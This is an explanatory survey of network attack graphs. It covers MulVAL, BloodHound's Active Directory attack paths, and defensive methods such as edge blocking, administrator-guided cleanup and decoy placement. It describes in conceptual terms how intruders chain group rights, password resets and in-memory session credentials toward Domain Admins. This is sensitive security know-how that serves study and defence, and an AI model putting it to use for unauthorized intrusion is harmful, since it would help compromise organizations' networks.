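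The most informative recent check of MulVAL itself uses puzzles with known answers. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) gave MulVAL the output of three modern scanners, along with new rules written with the help of language models. They ran it on 54 web-security puzzles in which the player must break into an application to get a hidden key. They had used the source code and published solutions to identify which kinds of flaw each puzzle requires.

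MulVAL found a route to its goal in all 54 puzzles. Its routes covered every kind of flaw that the intended solution requires in 28 puzzles, some of them in 2, and none in the other 24. On average, 83.9% of the routes had nothing to do with the intended solution. Stevanovic and Wachter note that some of these may be valid alternative attacks, but they did not test them.

Every puzzle has a solution, so the verdict "possible" was bound to be correct and is weak evidence of MulVAL's accuracy. The missing flaws are more informative. In 2012, the scanner and the privilege rule caused such omissions. Here, Stevanovic and Wachter say the possible causes include scanners that overlook evidence, faulty translation of scanner reports into facts, and missing rules, but they cannot yet tell how much each contributes. The logical search itself took a median of 2.7 seconds per puzzle.

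## BloodHound: shortest paths through Active Directory permissions

MulVAL missed 34 of the 40 break-ins in the Swedish exercise, partly because a scanner had overlooked the flaws the attackers used. Permissions are easier to collect than flaws, since a network must keep a record of them to enforce them. Most large organizations keep that record in Active Directory. BloodHound, a free program three security consultants released in 2016, reads the record and computes a shortest attack path from any account to control of the whole network.

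### What Active Directory records

A domain is a set of accounts and machines under common management, and Active Directory holds an object for each user, computer and group in it. Servers called domain controllers store these objects and check people's identities when they sign in.

Administrators usually grant rights to groups instead of individuals. A helpdesk group, for instance, might have full control of the staff's laptops. One group can contain another, whose members then get the same rights, so it is hard to tell who can do what. Justin Kohler of SpecterOps, the company that maintains BloodHound and sells a commercial version, describes an extreme case in *Yes, Active Directory Attack Paths are THIS Bad for Everyone* (2022). One network's list of local administrators had 31 entries, but 733,415 users had administrator rights when members of nested groups were counted.

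Administrators can also delegate control over the objects themselves. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) lists rights to reset a user's password, add members to a group, change an object's attributes or rewrite its permissions. A helpdesk needs to reset passwords, but anyone who can reset a colleague's password can sign in as that colleague. Some dangerous rights are so narrow that reviewers overlook them. According to SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025), permission to write a single attribute of an account can let an attacker register a new sign-in key for it and take it over without the password.

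A user who is signed in to a computer has a session there, and Windows keeps the session's credentials in memory. An intruder with administrator rights on the computer can copy those credentials and act as the user. A strong password or a second login step doesn't prevent this, because the user has already passed those checks.

Members of the Domain Admins group control the entire domain, but they are only part of Tier Zero, the set of accounts and machines whose control gives control of the whole network. Tier Zero also includes the domain controllers and any account with the right to copy the directory's stored credentials, a right that domain controllers need to synchronize with one another. Semperis, another security vendor, points out that it also includes anyone who can change permissions on the containers that hold privileged accounts.

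Microsoft recommends sorting everything in the directory into tiers. In Ngo's description, Tier 0 holds the most powerful accounts and machines, Tier 1 holds business servers and the people who run them, and Tier 2 holds ordinary users and workstations. An account may control objects in its own tier and below, but never above. Administrators also must not expose their credentials on lower-tier machines, for example by signing in to them. If everyone follows both rules, no single step leads to a higher tier, so no chain of steps can either, but one exception is enough to break this guarantee.

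### From chains built by hand to a graph

In SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), BloodHound's creators, Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder, recall how testers worked before the program existed. The built-in administrator account often had the same password on every computer, so control of one machine gave control of nearly all of them. When Microsoft released a tool that gives each machine its own password, Robbins thought penetration testing was over. But the tool had closed the easiest route and left many more open, and Robbins and others began chaining permissions into routes like those in Lambert's example, which need no software flaw.

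The three spent days or weeks building chains of 8 or 10 hops by hand, and knew they were finding only a few of those that existed. Robbins adapted a published script for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method of finding shortest routes, but the data for a network of 1,000 machines took gigabytes of memory. A friend told him that any graph database could find such routes instantly, and the three moved their data into one called Neo4j. Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder's *Finding Our Path* also credits Heat-ray, a 2009 system for choosing which permissions to remove, and a path-mapping tool from the French security agency ANSSI.

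They released BloodHound on August 6, 2016, with a talk called *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* at the hacker conference DEF CON. Its graph had three kinds of node (users, groups and computers) and three kinds of edge (memberships, administrator rights and sessions). Robbins says in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that this was enough to find attack paths in seconds that had previously taken days or weeks to find.

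Later versions added delegated rights, Active Directory's service for issuing digital certificates, and Entra ID, Microsoft's directory for cloud accounts. In August 2024 SpecterOps announced paths that cross between the cloud and the local network. *BloodHound Community Edition v8 Launches with OpenGraph* (McKernan, 2025) presents OpenGraph, which lets users add data from any other system, starting with GitHub, Snowflake, 1Password and Microsoft's SQL Server. A path might now run from an employee's Entra account to their GitHub account, and from there to the code the company runs for its customers. IT Brief UK reports that the commercial version also covers Amazon's cloud and the identities that Microsoft assigns to AI agents.

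### Three routes to Domain Admins

A companion program, SharpHound, collects the data from Active Directory and the machines, and AzureHound does the same for Entra ID. BloodHound turns this data into a graph, where an edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can gain control of the second.

BloodHound's search is simpler than MulVAL's. A MulVAL rule may require several facts at once, but a BloodHound edge requires only control of the node where it starts, so any directed path through the graph is an attack path.

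Suppose an intruder has the account of an ordinary user, U, and wants the powers of Domain Admins, D. The network contains these edges:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U → G1 | U belongs to the helpdesk group G1 |
| G1 → C1 | Members of G1 administer the computer C1 |
| C1 → A1 | The administrator A1 is signed in to C1 |
| A1 → D | A1 belongs to Domain Admins |
| U → C2 | U administers the test computer C2 |
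| C2 → S | S, an account that a backup program uses, is signed in to C2 |
| S → G2 | S may add members to the group G2 |
| G2 → A2 | Members of G2 may reset A2's password |
| A2 → D | A2 may add members to Domain Admins |
| S → G3 | S belongs to the group G3 |
| G3 → C3 | Members of G3 administer the server C3 |
| C3 → A3 | The administrator A3 is signed in to C3 |
| A3 → A2 | A3 may reset A2's password |

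They form three routes:

- Route 1: U-G1-C1-A1-D (4 hops)
- Route 2: U-C2-S-G2-A2-D (5 hops)
- Route 3: U-C2-S-G3-C3-A3-A2-D (7 hops)

Breadth-first search explores the graph in rounds. Starting from U, it first lists the nodes one hop away, G1 and C2. In the second round it follows the edges out of those two nodes and adds C1 and S, and in the third it adds A1, G2 and G3. In the fourth it follows the edge from A1 and finds D. The program records how it reached each node, so it can trace Route 1 back from D through A1, C1 and G1 to U.

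No shorter route exists, because the search would have reached D in an earlier round if a route of three hops or fewer did. The search also takes little computation, since it lists each node once and follows each edge at most once. In Cyber Defense Magazine's *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*, Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps puts the average domain at 130,000 identities and resources with 3.5 million abusable relationships between them. An ordinary computer can check that many edges in seconds.

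If A1 signs out of C1, Route 1 disappears and a new search finds D by Route 2 in the fifth round. If an administrator then removes G2's right to reset A2's password, the search finds D by Route 3 in the seventh round. Neither change stops an intruder who can run the search again. Removing A2's right to add Domain Admins would close both Routes 2 and 3, but Route 1 would reopen as soon as A1 signed in to C1 again.

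Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* that attackers prefer short routes because these take less time and offer fewer chances to fail. For illustration, they assume that each hop fails 5% of the time, so a route of x hops succeeds with probability 0.95ˣ. That gives 0.81 for Route 1, 0.77 for Route 2 and 0.70 for Route 3.

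With differences this small, the shortest route may well not be the safest. If security software monitors C1 and stealing A1's credentials there works only half the time, Route 1 succeeds with probability 0.95³ × 0.5, or about 0.43, and even the seven-hop route is a better choice. Hops also differ in what the intruder must do. U already belongs to G1, so that hop takes no action, whereas resetting A2's password locks A2 out and may prompt a call to the helpdesk.

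Estimating these probabilities is the hard part, but an attacker who can do it can still use a standard algorithm. Each edge gets the length −ln p, where p is the chance that its step succeeds. Adding the lengths along a route then corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so if the steps succeed or fail independently, Dijkstra's algorithm returns the route most likely to work.

### How many users have a path

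The figure people usually cite comes from Atkinson, who writes that on average over 70% of users in a domain have at least one attack path to Tier Zero. SpecterOps (2025) repeats it in a datasheet for the commercial version. Ngo attributes it to "surveyed networks", but Atkinson doesn't mention a survey and gives no sample, period or method.

He refers to an analysis of 2 billion abusable relationships. If the figure of 3.5 million per domain comes from the same data, the sample may have been about 570 domains. The domains probably belonged to SpecterOps' customers, and some organizations presumably buy such a product because they already suspect a problem.

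The average may also hide large differences between domains. Ordinary accounts in a domain belong to a group called Domain Users, so one excessive right for that group gives nearly everyone a path. SpecterOps has found networks in which Domain Users had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years. If seven domains in ten had an error of this kind and the other three had no paths, the average would be about 70%, although no domain would be close to that figure.

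Atkinson also counts paths, not successful attacks, so an intruder might not succeed from all of the 70% of user accounts that have a path. Steps that use a permission should still fail less often than the public attack programs that Holm and Rodhe tried, because the network is meant to allow those steps.

Figures from outside SpecterOps measure other things. Ngo cites a 2020 survey by Enterprise Management Associates in which penetration testers fully compromised up to 82% of the networks they assessed. This is a share of networks rather than users, and the testers may have exploited software flaws as well as permissions. Ngo also cites Microsoft's finding that 88% of organizations affected by a cyberattack had not followed best practice for Active Directory. Without a comparison group of organizations that escaped attack, this is weak evidence that poor practice was the cause. Atkinson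 says that Active Directory played some part in 90% of the breaches that the security company Mandiant had recently investigated. A high share is to be expected, since he also says that about 95% of enterprises rely on Active Directory.

Huy Kha of Semperis reviewed the company's 2025 assessments of Active Directory networks and listed the ten most common risks. Paths to Tier Zero created by misconfigured permissions are first on the list. Semperis also sells security products, but it has no stake in SpecterOps' number. Such paths are evidently common in large organizations, but the outside evidence does not establish what percentage of users have one.

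### Why the paths come back

Many organizations never close the paths they know about. McKernan reports repeatedly hearing from penetration testers that they map the paths, write the report, and find the same issues a year later.

Even after an organization cleans up its permissions, everyday work opens new attack paths. If an administrator signs in to an employee's workstation with a Tier Zero account to fix a problem, the workstation has an edge to Tier Zero for as long as the credentials stay in memory. A review of permissions would not find this path because no permission has changed.

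Other edges appear because people need access to do their jobs. Ngo describes employees with responsibilities in several tiers who get one account with rights in all of them. Microsoft advises giving such people a separate account for each tier, which means more accounts to manage and more signing in and out. In a 2021 announcement on Business Wire, SpecterOps claimed that organizations almost never implement tiering correctly, if they do so at all. SpecterOps was launching the commercial version of BloodHound and had reason to stress the problem, but Ngo also says drift from the tier model is hard to avoid in day-to-day operations.

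Old permissions also accumulate because administrators are often afraid to remove them. Kohler writes that Active Directory administrators typically stay in the role for two to five years, so a ten-year-old network may have had four or five teams. The current team often can't tell whether a strange permission is a mistake or deliberate, or what would stop working without it.

### Gaps in the map

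A BloodHound graph describes the network at the time of collection, and its session data goes out of date within hours. A scan late in the evening may miss a path that exists every morning.

Checking several scans one at a time doesn't solve this. Suppose in the example S is signed in to C2 only on Mondays and A3 is signed in to C3 only on Thursdays. No single scan would contain Route 3, but an intruder could take S's credentials on Monday, use them to get into C3 and wait there for A3. Ngo models such routes as sequences of edges that become available in chronological order.

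Collection is often incomplete. Security Boulevard's *Defining the Undefined* notes that the visible paths depend on the scope of the collection and the permissions of the account that runs it. Defenders can give the collector all the access it needs, while an intruder has only the access they have captured so far. Guo and colleagues assume that an attacker can use SharpHound to learn every edge, which is a cautious assumption for a defender but probably overestimates what a newly arrived intruder can learn.

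Defenders can also detect the collection itself. Atkinson, who hosted the anniversary discussion for SpecterOps, thinks defenders probably took a while after the release to work out how to detect it. They then began to monitor network traffic for it and to look for files with BloodHound's name on them. Atkinson now considers collection the hardest part of using the tool in an attack.

Even a complete collection can miss a path if the graph has no edge for one of its steps. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one server. Once connected to Active Directory, an ESXi server gave full control of itself to members of any group named "ESX Admins", regardless of who had created the group. These servers often run domain controllers, so whoever controlled the group could often take over the whole domain. In several real networks, SpecterOps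 found paths to this group from groups as broad as Authenticated Users. But the last step, from the group to the server, depended on a rule inside ESXi, so a graph of Active Directory permissions would not have contained it.

### Use in attack and defense

BloodHound's developers wrote it for their own authorized attacks, but the underlying tactic is older. According to SpecterOps, Schroeder's 2015 talk on locating administrators' sessions drew on leaked US National Security Agency documents that described compromising system administrators as a way into foreign networks.

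Other programmers soon built tools that execute the paths BloodHound finds. *The Industrial Revolution Of Lateral Movement* (Beery, 2017) dates the first demonstration of one such tool, GoFetch, to November 2016, three months after BloodHound's release.

Defenders use the same graph to find permissions they can remove. In SpecterOps' *BloodHound and the Adversary Resilience Methodology*, Robbins and Vazarkar describe a network where they found dangerous permissions and checked the logs for signs of use. After 14 months they had found none, so they removed the permissions, and nothing broke. Five months later, PrivExchange, an attack that exploits excessive permissions of Microsoft's mail server, was widely reported.

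Most organizations do not yet work this way continuously. SpecterOps surveyed more than 500 security and identity leaders for its *2026 Trends in Identity Attack Path Management* (2026). Of their organizations, 35% had fully implemented a product for managing attack paths and 39% evaluated their paths continuously. The true shares may be lower, since people who answer such a survey are probably more interested in the subject than most. In an organization that checks only occasionally, an intruder who has just run SharpHound may have a more recent map than the defenders.

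## Blocking paths when the attacker can see the changes

An organization that maps its own attack paths usually finds more than it can close. Each change takes an administrator's time and may stop somebody from working, so the defender can make only a limited number. Edge blocking means removing or guarding single steps in the graph, and the defender has to choose the few steps to block that would leave the attacker worst off.

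### Hitting every route

In the example network, a user U could reach the group Domain Admins, D, by three routes:

- Route 1: U-G1-C1-A1-D
- Route 2: U-C2-S-G2-A2-D
- Route 3: U-C2-S-G3-C3-A3-A2-D

To cut U off, the defender must block at least one step on every route. Such a set of steps is called a hitting set, and the smallest possible one is a minimum hitting set. Here it has two steps. Blocking C1-A1 closes Route 1, and blocking C2-S closes the other two. One block can't be enough because Route 1 shares no step with the others.

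Oleg Sheyner and Jeannette Wing reduced the defender's problem to minimum hitting set for attack graphs in which each node is a state of the whole network. A single countermeasure, such as a patch, can remove many edges from these graphs, which makes the problem NP-hard. No known method solves every case without its running time growing extremely fast as the cases get larger. A greedy method, which repeatedly chooses the countermeasure that closes the most remaining routes, is fast but may use more countermeasures than necessary.

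Steven Noel and Sushil Jajodia of George Mason University worked on minimum-cost hardening, which assigns a cost to each change and looks for the cheapest set that protects the goal. They restricted the changes to facts an administrator can alter directly, such as an unpatched flaw or a firewall rule. In Ou's network with the file server, for instance, the defender can either patch the web server or close both ways of altering the shared files, whichever costs less.

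The problem is easier on a BloodHound graph, where no step requires several conditions at once. If the defender can block edges individually, finding the set that separates U from D with the least effort is the minimum-cut problem. Standard algorithms solve it quickly on large graphs without listing every route. The problem is hard when the defender can't block the whole cut and has to decide which routes to leave open.

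### Heat-ray and 197,631 machines

BloodHound's developers credit *Heat-ray*, an earlier system that Microsoft researchers tested on a real organization (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009). The researchers analyzed 8.5 days of records from March 2007, covering 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. Their graph had about 350,000 nodes and 4.5 million edges, which represented sign-ins, administrator rights and group memberships.

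Heat-ray looks for a sparsest cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. It doesn't focus on a single target such as Domain Admins, because an organization can't accept the loss of thousands of ordinary desktops either. Finding an exact solution is again NP-hard, so the program uses an estimate. It samples shortest paths between nodes and treats the number that cross each edge as the benefit of removing that edge.

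The program also needs an estimate of how much trouble removing each edge would cause. Nobody could enter millions of these estimates by hand, so Heat-ray starts with equal estimates and shows the administrator 900 proposals at a time, each to remove one edge or a group of edges. Accepting a proposal implies that the benefit outweighs the trouble, and rejecting it implies the opposite. The program uses these answers to fit a formula that estimates the trouble from 12 simple features, such as the number of accounts and machines connected to each end of the edge.

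Before any changes, an intruder starting on any one of 981 out of 1,000 randomly chosen machines could have taken over more than 1,000 others. One round of changes reduced that number from 981 to 453, and ten rounds reduced it to 41. The first round included only nine removals of administrator rights from groups, some of which had thousands of members, and 69 corrections to scripts that signed in to many machines with powerful accounts. From the third round on, most changes restricted where powerful administrators could sign in. Of 9,000 proposals over the ten rounds, 1,745 were acceptable. The whole exercise took less than three hours, not counting the time spent making the changes.

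The 96% reduction applies to the edited graph. Dunagan and colleagues judged the proposals by guidelines they had developed with the organization's administrators, and they did not report an attack on the network after the changes. Some starting points remained because people with important duties have to sign in somewhere. With 41 left in 1,000, an intruder who compromises machines at random would need about 24, on average, to find one that leads to a thousand others. Needing 24 machines instead of one is a large improvement, but a patient intruder could still compromise that many.

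### The attacker moves second

Heat-ray scores edges without predicting how an attacker would respond to the changes. Guo and several colleagues at the University of Adelaide included that response by modeling the problem as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The defender first blocks at most b edges, chosen from those the organization can spare. The attacker sees which edges are blocked and takes the best remaining path.

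In their 2021 version, Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker starts from one of s entry accounts, chosen at random, as when some employee falls for a malicious email. Each hop succeeds 95% of the time. If ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest unblocked path from entry account i, the defender chooses the blocks to minimize

(0.95^ℓ₁ + 0.95^ℓ₂ + … + 0.95^ℓₛ) / s

An account with no remaining path adds zero to the sum.

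In the example, U is the only entry account:

| Blocked steps | Shortest remaining path | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hops | 0.81 |
| C1-A1 | 5 hops | 0.77 |
| C1-A1 and S-G2 | 7 hops | 0.70 |
| C1-A1 and C2-S | None | 0 |

The defender uses two blocks in each of the last two rows. Blocking S-G2 makes the attacker take the longer route through G3, which lowers the chance of success by only about 0.07, while blocking C2-S ends the attack.

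The defender may not be able to block C2-S. Suppose U needs the test computer C2, the backup account S has to run there, and A2 has to manage Domain Admins. Then U-C2, C2-S and A2-D must all stay. These are the only steps that Routes 2 and 3 share, so the defender needs three blocks, one on each route. With a budget of two blocks, the defender can at best force the attacker to take a path of seven hops.

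### Why exact answers are hard, and when they are not

With one entry account, this is the shortest-path interdiction problem, which is NP-hard. Guo and colleagues prove that it stays hard even when no attack path exceeds a fixed length, so the short attack paths in real networks don't by themselves make it easy. The problem is W[1]-hard in the budget, which means that running times on large graphs can probably still be very long even when the budget is small.

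The search becomes manageable if the number of entry accounts is also small. The program finds the shortest path from one of them. The attacker's result from that account won't change unless the defender blocks an edge on that path, so the program only has to try blocking each of those edges, plus the option of giving up on the account. In the example, the first useful block must be one of the four edges on Route 1, and the second must be one of the five on Route 2. That leaves 20 combinations to check instead of the 78 possible pairs among 13 edges.

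A better method uses the graph's shape. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* that these graphs resemble trees, because administrators tend to arrange accounts and machines by department. Extra edges represent exceptions, such as someone in human resources who needs data from marketing. Most nodes on the way to Domain Admins have only one useful way forward, so the attacker has a real choice at only a few of them.

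Between two such places, the defender never needs more than one block, and it is best placed on the last step that can be blocked, since other routes may have joined by then. In the example, the attacker has a choice only at U and S. Four stretches of path leave these nodes, and their last steps are A1-D, C2-S and A2-D, which is the last step of both stretches out of S. The program can therefore ignore the other ten edges. If U-C2, C2-S and A2-D can't be blocked because the business needs them, the candidates become A1-D, G2-A2 and A3-A2, and the defender must block all three to cut U off.

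After this reduction, standard optimization software solved the problem in a tenth of a second or less on graphs of up to 12,001 nodes. A more general method, which also relies on the graph being close to a tree, took over four hours to solve one of the same problems.

All of these graphs came from programs that imitate Active Directory, because organizations keep their real graphs secret. Real graphs may be harder for the fast method. The synthetic ones have three or four edges per node, while Heat-ray's had nearly 13. Many of the extra edges may not lead to Domain Admins and would be removed before the search begins, but nobody has shown that the fast method works as well on a large real network.

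### What five or ten blocks achieve

In the 2022 experiments the attacker could pick any of 20 entry accounts, all far from Domain Admins. Steps that used somebody's session failed 20% of the time and other steps 5%. Guo and colleagues made each edge blockable at random, with a higher chance the further it was from Domain Admins, on the reasoning that an employee's access is easier to withdraw than a server's. The table gives the attacker's average chance of success over ten trials:

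| Graph | Blocks | Greedy choice | Best fixed choice | Best random blocking found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 nodes, 18,795 edges | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.335 |
| | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.266 |
| 12,001 nodes, 45,780 edges | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.179 |
| | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| 3,015 nodes, 12,775 edges | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.300 |
| | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.190 |

The greedy method repeatedly blocks whichever single edge most reduces the attacker's chance of success. On two of the three graphs, doubling its budget gained nothing. It fails when the attacker has two equally good ways past some point. Blocking either one alone makes no difference, so the method never starts on them, whereas the exact method blocks both. With ten well-chosen blocks on the largest graph, the attacker's chance of success was less than a third of what it was with ten greedy ones.

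In the last column, the defender chooses the blocked edges at random. The attacker knows each edge's probability of being blocked but not which edges were chosen, and has to commit to one path. Randomizing can help the defender a great deal, although it gained nothing on the first graph with ten blocks. The benefit depends on the attacker not knowing which edges are blocked. In a fixed layout the choice is made once, and an intruder who maps the network afterward can see which permissions are gone. An intruder who reaches a blocked step can also turn back and try another route, which the game does not allow.

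Even the best fixed choice often left the attacker a fair chance of success. The percentages mean little, since the failure rates are assumptions and nobody carried out an attack. The comparison between methods is better evidence, and it suggests that an administrator with time for ten changes should plan them together.

### Choke points and the best cut

Administrators often start with choke points, the steps that many attack paths share. Commercial tools such as BloodHound suggest permissions to remove, and scoring each choke point is a natural way to rank them. A simple score counts the users whose shortest path to Domain Admins crosses the step, which is close to Heat-ray's measure of benefit. This score is easy to explain to a manager, but it rates each step separately, while the effect of a cut depends on all the removed steps together.

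Suppose 40 users can all pass through one step, from P to Q, and from there reach either of two administrators, X and Y, who both control Domain Admins (D). Another 10 users reach X another way, and 10 more reach Y. If the shortest paths of the 40 divide evenly between X and Y, P-Q has a score of 40, and X-D and Y-D have 30 each. A defender who can block two steps and chooses by score removes P-Q first, then one of the others, which leaves 10 users with a path. Removing X-D and Y-D instead would cut off all 60.

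Recalculating the score after each change wouldn't help here, because the first choice is already wrong. A score that counts every user who could use a step, by any path, would give 50 to each of X-D and Y-D and lead to the right choice. But that version can also mislead, by giving high scores to steps that attackers can easily replace. The score works best for finding promising candidates, with a cut algorithm to choose among them.

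Dunagan and colleagues tested cruder rankings on their real network. One ranked groups by the number of accounts in the group multiplied by the number of machines it administered. This identified 167 groups whose rights could be removed, compared with Heat-ray's 160, but removing those rights still left about half of the sampled machines as starting points for a large attack. A similar ranking of accounts, used to limit where they signed in, left more than three-quarters. Using both rankings together left about 240 machines in 1,000, compared with 41 for Heat-ray. Much of the risk evidently came from combinations that neither ranking captured.

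### Asking the administrator

Every method so far requires a list of the edges the business can give up, and usually nobody has written one. A permission that looks useless may be needed for a monthly payroll job. *Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test* (2023) describes a program that proposes removing one edge at a time. The administrator approves or rejects each removal, and the answer determines the next proposal. The process ends when no attack path is left, when the edges that the administrator has refused to remove form a complete attack path, or when the program reaches its limit on proposals.

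A cautious administrator can reject nearly every proposed change. *Adaptive Wizard for Removing Cross-Tier Misconfigurations in Active Directory* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen) therefore proposes showing the administrator a whole attack path and asking which of its steps to remove. In the example, the program might show Route 1 and let the administrator choose whether to remove U from the helpdesk group, remove the group's rights on C1, stop A1 from signing in to C1, or remove A1 from Domain Admins. Most administrators would presumably stop A1 from signing in to C1.

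The program plans its questions to minimize the expected number needed to eliminate all paths. Each edge has a confidence score for how safely it can be removed, and the program assumes that the administrator picks an edge with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of the scores on the path. If A1's sign-in scores 0.9 and the other three steps score 0.2 each, the assumed probability of picking the sign-in is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

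Ngo proves in the thesis that finding the best sequence of questions is at least as hard as calculating the probability that two points in an unreliable network stay connected, a problem with no known fast exact method. The most successful practical method looks four questions ahead and considers only a few promising paths each time. On synthetic graphs of 1,047 to 10,070 nodes, it needed 3.6 to 4.6 questions on average.

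Ngo also tested the method on a real network of 125,444 nodes and about 1.2 million edges, which an anonymous organization mapped with SharpHound in October 2022. The smallest cut contained 8 edges, but with a limit of 30 questions the method needed 18.6 questions on average. An administrator who chooses steps for ordinary reasons will often pick one that closes a single route when a neighboring step would have closed several. About twice the minimum still seems modest for a network of that size. The paths shown had fewer than three steps on average.

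These administrators were simulated, however, and they always removed something. In 512 trials on one synthetic graph, with a limit of ten questions, Ngo's method cut every path in 459 trials, while a program that asked about single edges did so in 144. Much of that advantage probably comes from a rule that forbids the answer "none of these". A real administrator may need every step on a path, and Dunagan and colleagues found a powerful account that had to sign in to tens of machines. When every step is needed, the single-edge program can at least report that no acceptable cut exists, so the organization knows it has to redesign the work or watch the path.

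In a later chapter, Ngo tries to infer more from each answer. If an administrator agrees to remove a permission because it is powerful and its owner is inactive, the program assumes the same answer for any permission that has those risks and others. This would greatly reduce the number of questions in a large network, but if the administrator had overlooked the payroll job, the program would repeat the mistake for many other permissions.

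### When a fixed layout is enough

Knowing the full layout doesn't help an attacker if the layout contains no route. In the example, two blocks remove all three routes, so neither a longer search nor a better search method will find one. This is the one clear case in which fixed controls defeat a fully informed attacker.

Lengthening the routes is a much weaker defense. If each hop succeeds 95% of the time, a path needs 45 hops before the attacker's chance of completing it falls below 10%. Those figures are also for a single attempt. If the attacker can start again after a failure, with the same chance each time, the chance of completing the seven-hop path within three attempts is about 97%.

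Blocking every route in the graph is sure to stop the intruder only if the graph is complete. The intruder may use a route that the graph lacks, such as one opened by the hidden rule about "ESX Admins" in VMware's software or by a flaw that a scanner missed, as in the Swedish exercise. The defender can allow for some of these gaps by assuming that certain machines are already compromised and blocking the paths from those as well. This requires more blocks, and at some point the business will refuse to accept them.

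Someone also has to maintain the cut. Suppose everyday work reopens some path on 1% of days. The chance of a whole year without an opening is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3%, and an intruder who already has an ordinary account can wait for one. SpecterOps (2025) advises organizations to find out why attack paths arise as well as closing them. This is sound advice because a rule that prevents an edge from forming is better than removing the same edge every month.

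Some of Heat-ray's proposals were rules of this kind. An organization can configure its sign-in servers to accept a powerful account only from a few secure machines. A1 then cannot leave credentials on C1, even by mistake, and the block stays in force without monitoring. Dunagan and colleagues intended administrators to run Heat-ray periodically, for instance to review each week's changes. These runs would also catch new edges that the rules did not cover.

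## Decoys placed on the attacker's likely path

A decoy is a false machine, account or credential whose use reveals or delays an attacker. It makes the attacker's map wrong, because some steps now lead nowhere or set off an alarm, but unlike edge blocking, it leaves every real route open. Ngo proposes decoys for routes that an organization can't close because people need every step on them.

A decoy machine answers network scans as a real server would. A decoy account appears in the directory with permissions an attacker would want, and a decoy credential sits in a file or a computer's memory, where an attacker may find and try it. Because nobody has an honest reason to use a decoy, its alarms are rarely false, as Ferguson-Walter (2022) points out in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*.

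### Predicting the search

A decoy does nothing until the attacker touches it, so the defender has to guess the attacker's route. The route is easiest to guess when the attacker searches systematically. BloodHound offers shortest paths by default, and a defender with the same data can find the same paths. In the example network, the shortest route from user U to Domain Admins passes through computer C1, while the two longer routes pass through C2. A defender with one decoy would put it at C1.

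*Attack Graph Obfuscation* (Polad, Puzis and Shapira, 2019) applies this idea to fake software flaws. It assumes that the attacker always takes the route that looks easiest and can't recognize a fake flaw before trying it. After a failure, the attacker keeps any privileges gained and plans again.

Suppose the easiest real route takes 10 units of effort, and a fake flaw creates a separate route that seems to take 7. The attacker spends 7 units on the fake route before discovering the deception, then 10 on the real one, for a total of 17. A fake route that seemed to take 12 would have no effect, because the attacker would never try it. The defender looks for the set of fake flaws that maximizes the attacker's total effort. Because this attacker never gives up, the fakes add effort and noise but don't prevent the break-in.

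### Ten decoys in an Active Directory graph

*Catch Me if You Can* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, 2023) models decoy placement as a game in which the defender places decoys on up to b nodes of the graph. An attacker who reaches a decoy fails. A simple attacker can't see the decoys and picks one of the shortest paths at random. A competent attacker sees them all and avoids them if a route without decoys exists. In the example, a decoy at C1 stops the simple attacker, but the defender needs a second one at C2 to stop the competent attacker.

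For each entry account i, let yᵢ be the number of shortest paths to Domain Admins and yᵢᴮ the number that avoid the decoys in plan B. Let Rᵢᴮ be 1 if any route at all avoids the decoys, and 0 otherwise. If a share φ of attackers are competent, the defender chooses B to minimize

Σᵢ [ φ · Rᵢᴮ + (1 − φ) · yᵢᴮ / yᵢ ]

Finding the best placement for decoys is as hard in theory as edge blocking, but standard optimization software again works well on graphs that resemble trees. It found the best placement against simple attackers on a graph of 137,315 nodes in about 15 seconds.

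The table shows attackers' average success rates on synthetic graphs with 50 random entry accounts and 10 decoys placed only on computers. In the last column, the competent attacker faces a plan designed for the simple attacker.

| Nodes in graph | Simple attacker | Competent attacker | Competent attacker, wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,123 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 5,997 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
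| 12,001 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 13,834 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 137,315 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A competent attacker, who knows where the decoys are, succeeds far more often than a simple one, who doesn't. On the smallest graph, this knowledge raises the success rate from 14% to 61% if the defender expects it, and to 99% if the defender doesn't. If the defender's plan allows for both attackers equally, the simple one succeeds 41% of the time and the competent one 63%. On the last two graphs, which imitate a real university's network at a tenth of its size and at full size, ten decoys barely affect a competent attacker.

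Even these figures probably overstate how well decoys work. In the model, a competent attacker who recognizes a decoy still can't pass through its node. In a real network, a decoy sits beside the genuine machines, so an intruder who recognizes it can ignore it. The competent attacker's results therefore apply better to closely monitored genuine machines than to decoys.

### Sessions that come and go

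Decoys placed to suit one snapshot of the network become less effective as people sign in and out. Ngo and colleagues tested this on a small graph where each possible session existed half the time. The simple attacker succeeded 80% of the time when the program placed decoys using one snapshot, and 73% of the time when it combined plans from thousands of snapshots. For the competent attacker, using more snapshots reduced the success rate from 97% to 89%, which was about the lowest possible.

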